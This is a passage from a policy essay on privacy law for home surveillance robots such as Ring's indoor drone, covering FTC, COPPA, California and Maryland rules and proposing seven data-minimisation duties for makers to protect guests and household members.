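The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act. The FTC relies mostly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a maker promised to destroy its video keys after 24 hours but kept them for a week, the FTC could act even if nobody had watched the video.

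Deception law best protects people who read the maker's promises, which guests rarely do. Unfairness law suits guests better because it does not depend on a promise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The friend has no access to the robot's settings and could hardly have avoided a patrol. Substantial injury is harder to show when only the owner can open the clip, but a leak would make the case much stronger. In its 2013 case against the camera maker TRENDnet, the FTC objected to lax security that had let hackers post live feeds from nearly 700 cameras, some of which showed babies asleep in their cots.

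The FTC has also protected people who, like the cleaner, never bought or signed up for the product. In 2021 it banned the company behind SpyFone, an app for secretly monitoring other people's phones, from the surveillance business. It also required the company to warn people whose phones might have carried the app. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, alleging that its system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves.

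But the FTC decides which cases to bring under section 5, and a guest cannot sue under it. The agency also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. Its strongest controls therefore often come from settlements like the one with Ring, which bind only the companies involved.

### Children's data

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (the COPPA rule) requires a parent's verifiable consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. The FTC amended it in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to meet most of the new requirements. The rule now lists faceprints and gait patterns as personal information. A company may keep a child's information only as long as a specific purpose reasonably requires, never indefinitely, and must publish a written retention policy. The company also needs separate parental consent for most disclosures to third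 parties.

These limits may not apply to the robot, though they would suit the eight-year-old in the invented household well. The rule covers services aimed at children and services whose operators actually know that they are collecting information from a child. A patrol robot is a product for adults, but if the app asked the owner to mark an enrolled face as a child's, the maker could hardly deny knowing that it was. The maker could still argue that the information came from the parent who enrolled the face and scheduled the patrols, since the law protects information collected from children, not everything adults supply about them.

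The rule is easier to apply to a robot that talks with the child. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings too long and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. The rule also applies more clearly to robots made for children. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Apitor, which makes programmable toy robots, because its app had let another company collect children's locations without parental consent.

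If a school friend comes to stay, that child's own parents have to give consent. They may not know the house has a robot, and they have no account through which the maker could ask them.

### California, Maryland and other states

About twenty states have general consumer privacy laws. These regulate companies, not householders, and most exempt smaller companies. California's law is among the most useful to guests because it defines a consumer as any resident of the state, whether or not they have bought anything. Its definition of collecting information also includes observing someone's behaviour.

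Section 1798.100 of California's Civil Code requires a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. The state's regulations base this test on what the consumer would reasonably expect, taking into account their relationship with the business. The friend has no relationship with the robot's maker and would probably not expect it to use a clip of them in bed to train software. The maker may respond that the owner, not the company, decides what the robot films, which is a fair point about patrol times but a much weaker one about what the company does with the pictures on its own servers.

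In California, the cleaner has the same protection as the friend, because the law covers people at work. Most other states exclude people acting in an employment context, so the cleaner may have no claim there. Those states' minimisation rules also tend to be weaker. Virginia's, for example, limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes the company has disclosed, so a company can collect more data by disclosing more purposes.

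Maryland's law breaks with this pattern. It took effect in October 2025 and has applied to companies' processing since April 2026. It limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service requested by the person the data describe. Sensitive data, which include biometric data and the data of a known child, must be strictly necessary for that product or service. The friend requested nothing, so on a literal reading the maker may not collect the friend's data at all. A court might avoid that result because it would make any home camera with cloud storage hard to sell. But the literal reading is workable for faceprints, because a robot can detect a burglar without measuring anyone's face.

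Officials again handle most enforcement. Californians can sue under their privacy law only over certain data breaches, and Maryland's attorney general enforces that state's law.

### Robot bills and federal attempts to override state law

No federal or state statute appears to specifically regulate what home robots may record. Restrictions such as the FCC's ban on foreign-made drones are based on where a machine is made and do not limit what an American-made one may record inside a home.

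The federal government has meanwhile tried to limit state regulation of AI. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also called for legislation to override many of them, with an exception for child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

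A minimisation rule like California's is not an obvious target, because it applies to all personal information, whether or not a company uses AI. A law aimed at robots that recognise people would be a more likely target. For guests, a federal privacy statute that replaced state privacy laws could matter more than any AI measure. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 would have replaced many of those laws and added a national minimisation duty, but Congress never passed it.

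### Who is protected in the invented household?

The table assumes that each law applies to the household. "Indirectly" means that a person benefits from a better product but has no specific right under that law.

| Law | Owner | Other adult | Child | Friend or cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, and receives the instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nobody has to tell them about the system |
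| EU radio-equipment rules | Yes | If they use the robot | If they use the robot | Indirectly |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, and receives security warnings | Warnings only if they use the robot | Indirectly | Indirectly, mainly through data minimisation |
| Data Act | Yes | If they co-own the robot | No | No |
| UK product security law | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the injury is substantial |
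| COPPA rule | As a parent | As a parent | If the maker knows it is collecting data from a child | Only a visiting child |
| California's privacy law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maryland's privacy law | Yes | Yes | Yes, with stricter limits | The friend, but probably not the cleaner |

Even where the law protects a guest, the information needed to use that protection tends to go to the owner. Anyone may complain to a regulator about a breach of the AI Act, but the friend would first have to discover that the robot compares faces. Under the Data Act, the buyer learns before paying how long the maker will store the data, but the friend may never hear of the 180-day period.

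Security warnings have the same gap. Suppose a hacker steals the March clips from the maker's servers in June. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker to inform affected users, in this case the owner. If the maker is a controller, the GDPR may also require it to tell the friend, because the theft of bedroom video is likely to put the friend at high risk. If the maker is only a processor, it has to notify the controller, which would be the owner, and the household exemption probably frees the owner from any duty to warn the friend. American breach-notification laws would rarely help either, since most of them cover data such as social security and bank account numbers, not bedroom video.

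## Which data-minimisation duties should the law place on home robots?

A guest, such as a friend staying in the spare room, is least likely to find out what a patrol robot has recorded. Lawyers, engineers and campaigners have proposed remedies since before these robots went on sale. They disagree mainly over whether the owner's consent is enough to cover everyone in the house and, if it isn't, whether the owner or the maker should have further duties.

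### Permission to enter and permission to record

The law professor Ryan Calo's book chapter *Robots and Privacy* (2012) identifies three ways robots affect privacy. They make surveillance easier, they give outsiders access to private places, and people respond to them socially. According to a summary of the chapter on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, the third matters because people react to humanlike machines as though somebody were present, so a robot can interrupt their solitude. Data minimisation cannot prevent this, since people would react the same way to a robot that recorded nothing. When Ring announced its first drone in 2020, the first concern Calo raised with GeekWire was that people could use it to watch others in their household.

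In *Robots in the Home*, an essay for a 2015 law symposium, Kaminski (2019) asks whether permission for a robot to be in a room is also permission to record there. US courts have given mixed answers to similar questions. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the ordinary licence to walk up to a house and knock did not let police bring a drug-sniffing dog onto the porch. In *Shulman v. Group W* (1998), California's Supreme Court let a car-crash victim sue over a nurse's recording of their conversation, although the victim knew that the nurse could hear and remember it. But a federal appeals court rejected a claim over secret filming by people posing as patients at an eye clinic, though it regarded unauthorised recording in a home as a greater threat to privacy.

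The distinction applies to the invented household, where the other adult may be glad of a robot that checks the back door without having agreed to let it store six months of breakfast videos. Kaminski suggests that the United States adopt general data privacy laws based on the Fair Information Practices, a set of principles from the 1970s that includes limits on collecting and using data. Proia, Simshaw and Hauser, in *Consumer Cloud Robotics and the Fair Information Practice Principles*, apply the same principles to robots that rely on cloud computing.

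*Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) proposes five design principles for home robots: data minimisation, purpose specification, use limitation, honest anthropomorphism, and dynamic feedback and participation. Honest anthropomorphism would rule out, for example, a robot that closes its "eyes" but keeps filming through another lens. Dynamic feedback and participation would let people see and influence what a robot is doing while it does it, which a privacy policy cannot do.

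### The case for relying on owners

There is a reasonable argument for leaving these decisions to owners, who know their households. An owner can plan a route that avoids private places, as Popular Science noted of the 2020 drone. Stacey on IoT, a technology newsletter, points out that buyers can find out what a robot collects before buying it, and assumes that they would get their family's agreement. The newsletter sees a real risk only when friends or neighbours visit, because they know nothing about the robot's data policies.

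Hartzog (2015) wants regulators to do somewhat more, recommending a "light but steady" response by the FTC that would protect consumers and let the industry grow. In *Who Regulates the Robots?*, a review of that article, Kaminski (2015) praises its account of the FTC's powers but doubts that any one agency should lead. She cites Meg Jones's point that the FTC is poorly equipped to handle the "Internet of Other People's Things". A home robot falls into this category when it records a guest.

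Law professor Daniel Solove doubts that consent protects even the buyer. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argued that people rarely read privacy notices, cannot foresee how companies will later combine their data, and deal with too many companies to manage each one. He also warned that overriding people's choices for their own good would reduce their freedom. His *Murky Consent* (2024) proposes treating most privacy consent as doubtful, so that a company gets only a limited licence and still has duties.

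*Your Robot Might Be Inadvertently or Deliberately Spying on You*, by Eleshin, Iradukunda and colleagues, provides some support for Solove's view. They looked for the privacy policies of 20 US robotics companies and found 17. They counted 16 companies as obtaining explicit consent, but say that for most companies a customer consents merely by buying a product or visiting the website. Most of the 20 companies made industrial robots, so the study is only weak evidence about patrol robots.

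An owner's consent is a weak basis for recording guests, because the guests did not give it. The argument for relying on owners therefore works for an owner who lives alone and has no visitors, and gets weaker with each additional person who enters the home.

Digital-rights groups want more protection but seek it in different ways. EFF has long asked for end-to-end encryption by default. In *Amazon Ring's New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy*, Guariglia and Budington (2026) write for EFF that customers should think twice before buying the drone. That advice is sensible but does not help a cleaner whose employer has already bought one. The campaign group Fight for the Future urged its supporters to ask the FCC to protect consumers from Amazon's indoor drone. Mozilla's reviewer was more measured about the 2020 model, finding it creepy but welcoming its preset flight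 paths and the dock that hides the camera.

A government could also ban the product. Germany banned a talking doll called My Friend Cayla as an "illegal espionage apparatus", according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Moving Into Physical Products and Out of Regulatory Reach*. A ban suits a toy with a hidden microphone better than a loud robot that is useful for checking a burglar alarm.

Writers in 2025 and 2026 have focused on people who never accepted any terms. Liu and colleagues want makers to stop relying on disclaimers that pass responsibility to owners, and to design products that protect bystanders. AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* objects that a company selling across the United States must follow at least 15 state privacy frameworks, none of them designed for guests' consent or detailed maps of homes. CLM, a professional body for insurance claims and litigation,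 puts the number at about 20 in a 2026 article. This complaint supports one clear set of duties more than it supports having none, although makers could also use it to argue against new rules.

### Seven possible duties

The table sets out seven duties that a legislature could impose.

| Duty | Who would bear it | Harm it would prevent | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recording while people are home, unless someone there asks | The maker | An archive of people's private lives | Run a patrol in an occupied test flat and look for a clip |
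| A light and a sound during filming | The maker; the owner must leave them on | Secret filming | Try to disable them in the software |
| On-device analysis by default | The maker | Access by staff, hackers and others through the company | Measure what the robot sends over Wi-Fi |
| Deletion after 72 hours by default | The maker; an owner who wants longer sets an end date | A searchable record of habits | Look for a test clip, and any text made from it, on the fourth day |
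| A guest mode that needs no account | The maker; the owner must leave it working | Filming of people who have no control over the settings | Ask a stranger to use it without instructions |
| No use of video for training unless everyone filmed agrees | The maker | Strangers viewing intimate video, and uses that nobody can undo | Audit the agreements behind a sample of training clips |
| No advertising use, and no searches for third parties | The maker | Use of home life for other people's purposes | Inspect the company's records of who used the data and why |

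### Keeping the robot docked while people are home

The first duty would remove nearly all the video of people from the hypothetical household's archive. It would reduce security only slightly, because few burglaries happen during scheduled patrols. Ring advertised its earlier drone for a similar use, as a camera that could move around a room "when you're away".

The rule has to define who can ask for a patrol. If a tap in the owner's app counts, the owner can ask from work, and the rule doesn't protect the cleaner. It would be better to require someone in the house to press a button on the robot or arm the alarm for the night. With the alarm armed, the robot could take off if a window sensor tripped at three in the morning. It might film the friend on the landing, but this would happen a few times a year at most instead of six times a day.

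The rule concerns recording, so it need not prevent a live view that the robot does not store. Banning live views too would raise a serious objection, because an owner at work could not check on an elderly mother who had fallen at home and couldn't reach the button. The mother could agree in advance to live checks when she doesn't answer the phone. If dementia prevents her from agreeing, an unanswered call is still a much better reason to look than a timetable.

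Anyone at home can override this default by pressing a button, so it restricts owners far less than a ban would. Some owners would still object that the law has no business telling them how to use a camera in their own home. That would be a strong argument against a ban, but it is a weak one here, and it overlooks the other adult and the child, who live there too.

The robot will sometimes start a patrol in a house it has wrongly classified as empty. If it then detects someone while the alarm is off, it should erase the clip and return to its dock.

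### Lights and sounds

A duty to show that the robot is filming would cost makers little. Ring already designs its robots to be seen and heard. A maker can also wire the recording light to the camera's power supply, so software can't turn on one without the other. The robot's noise may warn a burglar, who could hit the robot or hide, but most owners would be content if the burglar left.

Courts and owners may treat a signal as permission. French law already comes close to this by presuming that people consent if they know about the filming and could have objected. A statute could prevent this by stating that a light, a noise or a sign never counts as consent. With that addition, the duty to signal is worth having, but it can't replace keeping the robot docked, because the drone is already filming a friend by the time they hear it.

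### A guest mode without an account

Kaminski observed in 2015 that the usual system of notice and choice may work poorly for robots, because some give people no way to enter a privacy choice. A button that sends the robot to its dock would solve this problem for anyone who can reach the robot.

A burglar could press the button too, but the maker can disable it while the alarm is armed. When the alarm is off, the first duty already requires the robot to be in its dock, so the burglar would gain nothing by pressing it.

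Guest mode is harder to make useful for people who are afraid to use it. A cleaner may worry that docking the robot will look like hiding something, and an abusive partner may punish anyone who does it. The app should therefore show only that the robot is docked, not who docked it or when. Many people will still not use guest mode, so it should only supplement a protective default.

### Recognising guests in order to protect them

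A maker might offer to recognise guests who have refused filming and leave them out of the video. A guest who objected to face analysis would then have to enrol a faceprint to avoid being filmed.

Recognition errors would also make the robot keep footage of the wrong people. If it failed to recognise the friend in the earlier example, it would archive footage of them, and it might leave out a burglar who resembled the friend.

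Recording only people who have agreed still involves processing the faces of those who haven't, because the robot has to compare every face to find the ones it may record. The alternatives differ in what information the robot needs about a guest.

| Way of sparing a guest | What the robot learns about the guest | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing faces with a list of people who refuse | A faceprint, which it keeps for as long as the refusal lasts | The robot films the guest |
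| Blurring every face that it does not recognise | A faceprint, which it could erase at once | The guest's face stays sharp |
| Giving the guest a tag or an alarm code | That someone with the tag or code is in the house | The robot films a guest who left the tag in a coat |
| Docking the robot whenever the alarm is off | Nothing | The robot films a guest if someone arms the alarm with the guest inside |

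The last method needs no personal data about the guest, and its mistakes are rare and easy to understand. A legislature that wants to protect guests should therefore base the rule on the state of the house rather than the identity of the people in it. The paradox arises only if the robot films everyone by default and has to make exceptions.

Face comparison could still help a household where the other adult often comes home late, forgets the code and trips the alarm, because recognition would save everyone a fright. The law could allow it only after an alarm, and require the robot to compare faces on the device and immediately delete any faceprint that doesn't match. On the earlier assumptions, the robot would then compare faces on about 12 flights a year instead of 2,190. A guest who tripped the alarm would still be scanned, so this is a compromise, and an owner who can manage with codes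 should use them instead.

### The intruder's interest in not being filmed

A burglar has a weak interest in not being filmed. Data protection law covers suspects too, and it was a suspect who complained about František Ryneš's camera. Burglars also keep some rights against householders in other areas of law. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's Supreme Court upheld damages for a man who was shot by the owners' spring gun after breaking into an empty farmhouse. Filming is much milder than shooting, and it serves the legitimate aim of helping the police identify the burglar.

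The better reason to limit the filming of intruders is that the robot cannot tell who is an intruder. By the earlier figures, the household would have about 1,000 needless alarms for each burglary. If one in 100 came from a person with a right to be there, the robot would film ten such people for every burglary. They might include the cleaner, a neighbour who feeds the cat or a grown-up child with an old key. A rule that denied intruders privacy would in practice deny it to these people too.

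A robot should be allowed to record anyone it finds after an alarm, in full colour and without asking for consent. It should delete the clip after 72 hours unless the owner marks it as evidence. The owner could give the clip to the police, an insurer or a court, and a burglar should have no right to have it deleted while a case or claim is possible. These rules would give a burglar very little protection against identification, which seems right.

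The owner should not be free to publish the clip, because an owner who has misjudged the situation cannot recall a video that thousands of people have seen. An angry owner will find this restriction hard to accept. Publication might help to catch the burglar, but the police can publish footage when they need the public's help, as the FBI did in the Guthrie case.

### On-device analysis

Analysing video inside the robot is the most expensive of the seven duties. Cloud computing can make robots lighter and cheaper, as Proia and colleagues explain, and the low price of Ring's drone depends on it. A strict rule could mean that only richer households can afford a patrol robot, or it could make drones heavier, so that they do more damage when they hit someone.

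A narrower duty would avoid most of this cost. The robot would have to detect people using its own processor, and could send servers only the pictures needed for steering. The servers would have to delete those pictures as soon as they had used them to steer the robot, and could not search or describe them.

If a robot did everything on board, anyone with access to the home's router could easily check that it wasn't sending out video. An eight-minute patrol produces 120 megabytes of video at a modest two megabits a second, while an alert about a person in the kitchen needs less than a kilobyte. A robot that steers through the cloud sends video out of the house whether or not the servers discard it afterwards, so only an auditor inside the company can find out if they do. The narrower duty is worth accepting for now, but it depends on trusting an auditor, and lawmakers should tighten it as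 on-board computing gets cheaper.

### A short default retention period

A 72-hour default would be useful even though owners could lengthen the retention period on the first day, because people often leave settings alone. Nearly all of Ring's customers did so with two-factor authentication when it was optional. The default is even more important when it protects guests, who cannot change it themselves.

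An extension should also expire, so an owner who lengthens the retention period for a holiday does not have to remember to shorten it afterwards. The same limit should apply to text descriptions and the log of who was in which room.

A short default retention period would still hurt a cleaner who needed old video to answer an accusation of theft, though less so if anyone in the household could save a clip. The case for it is nonetheless among the strongest of the seven, because it costs makers almost nothing and limits the damage from every later leak, demand for footage or quarrel.

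### Training on household video

Software trained on video from many real homes makes fewer mistakes in them. If makers used only video from volunteers, the software might work worse for the kinds of families that seldom volunteer, which could include ethnic groups for which face recognition already makes more errors. If the law also required everyone in a clip to agree to its use, one guest's refusal would prevent makers from using the whole clip.

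These drawbacks are smaller than they look. If only one household in 100 could supply a clip that everyone in it had agreed to share, a company with a million robots would still have 10,000 homes to learn from. It could pay families from under-represented groups to take part. It could also freely use video of empty rooms if the owner agreed, which would help robots navigate and deal with cases like the coat on the chair.

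Ring already restricts which customers' videos it uses for training, so the industry can work with some form of limit on training video. The law would also require agreement from the friends and cleaners who are recorded, as well as from the account holder. A cleaner's agreement means little if the job may depend on it, so makers should leave video of domestic workers out of training altogether.

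European lawmakers are considering moving in the other direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests, instead of consent, to develop AI. People would have an unconditional right to object, but that right is of little use to a guest who does not know the company has the video.

A company's promises about training also need to hold after the company is sold. Eleshin and colleagues describe a scenario in which parents buy a learning robot for their disabled child and stop using it after three years. A larger company later buys the maker and merges the child's records with other people's data to build new products, without telling the family. A legal duty would bind the buyer as well as the original maker.

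### Advertising and searches for other people

A home robot's maps and video are valuable for purposes other than security. Kaminski expected companies to want such data to target advertising and find needs they could fill. In an interview summarised in TWiT's *Is Amazon’s Ring Drone Cam a Privacy Risk?* (2026), EFF's Guariglia was similarly concerned that the drone's maps could be useful to marketers or dangerous after a breach. A ban on using the data for advertising would cost makers some income and might raise the robot's price slightly. But it would not weaken home security, so security is not a good reason to oppose it.

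Searches for third parties are harder to judge because they may serve a good purpose. Ring's Search Party looks for lost dogs, and a similar feature could look for a missing child. But a search through indoor video examines everyone in every home that takes part. A missing child is very unlikely to be in a stranger's home unless the stranger is hiding the child, and someone doing that is unlikely to join the search. Outdoor cameras are far more useful for this. The police could still get particular clips in the usual ways, so the law can reasonably prohibit automated searches of indoor video for other people.

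This duty is the hardest to check from outside the company. Someone who sees an advertisement for a larger sofa can't tell whether the company used their floor plan to target it. A regulator would need access to the company's internal records and the power to impose penalties large enough to discourage lying about them.

### Owners or makers?

The owner decides when the robot flies, and should bear the duties for conduct that the maker cannot control. For example, only the owner can tell a friend about the robot a week before a visit or decide not to post a clip. An owner who employs a cleaner should also have an employer's duties.

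Nearly every other duty is better placed on the maker. A regulator can check a million robots by testing one model in a laboratory. To find out whether an owner kept the robot docked on a given day, an inspector would have to examine the household's records or look inside the house, and the inspection could intrude more than the robot did. The household exemption exists partly to keep the authorities out of family life, and duties on makers leave it intact.

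Makers also choose the defaults and write the updates. Liu and colleagues count it as a threat to bystanders when companies add new features, such as continuous recording or face recognition, without renewed consent. An owner who accepts an update cannot easily judge how it will affect a cleaner working in the home. The seven duties should therefore apply to updates as well as to new robots.

Owners can misuse even a well-designed robot, so its maker should not be liable when an owner covers the indicator light with tape or carries the robot into an occupied bedroom. But the maker should be liable if its app lets owners turn the light off.

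Regulators will need an agreed way to test these machines. *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with 22 people about robots that coach people in wellbeing. Participants asked how anyone could know that such a robot was safe. The paper also cites earlier work that found a regulatory gap for robots in private homes. A published test, similar to the checks in the table, would give makers certainty and let buyers compare products.

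In the United States, robot makers may also claim a constitutional right to record. Kaminski describes a company that used this argument against a Utah law on number-plate readers, and the state then limited the law to the police. She thinks the privacy of the home might outweigh such a claim, but is not sure courts would agree. Duties about default settings should be easier to defend than bans, because owners can still choose to film.

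Kaminski and colleagues acknowledge that regulating a technology so early has drawbacks. A detailed rule about propellers or server locations could soon be out of date. The duties on retention, guest mode and filming an occupied house are less likely to become outdated because they apply equally to a robot that flies, rolls or walks. But if lawmakers wait, makers will design their apps, prices and subscriptions around long archives and will then resist changing them.

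Guests need a remedy of their own, whoever has the duties. Liu and colleagues point out that when regulators act against camera companies, the direct benefits almost always go to users. In the Ring case, the FTC sent refunds to Ring's customers, not to the guests their cameras had filmed. A law that placed these duties on makers should let guests complain about a breach without having an account, and claim compensation without suing the host.
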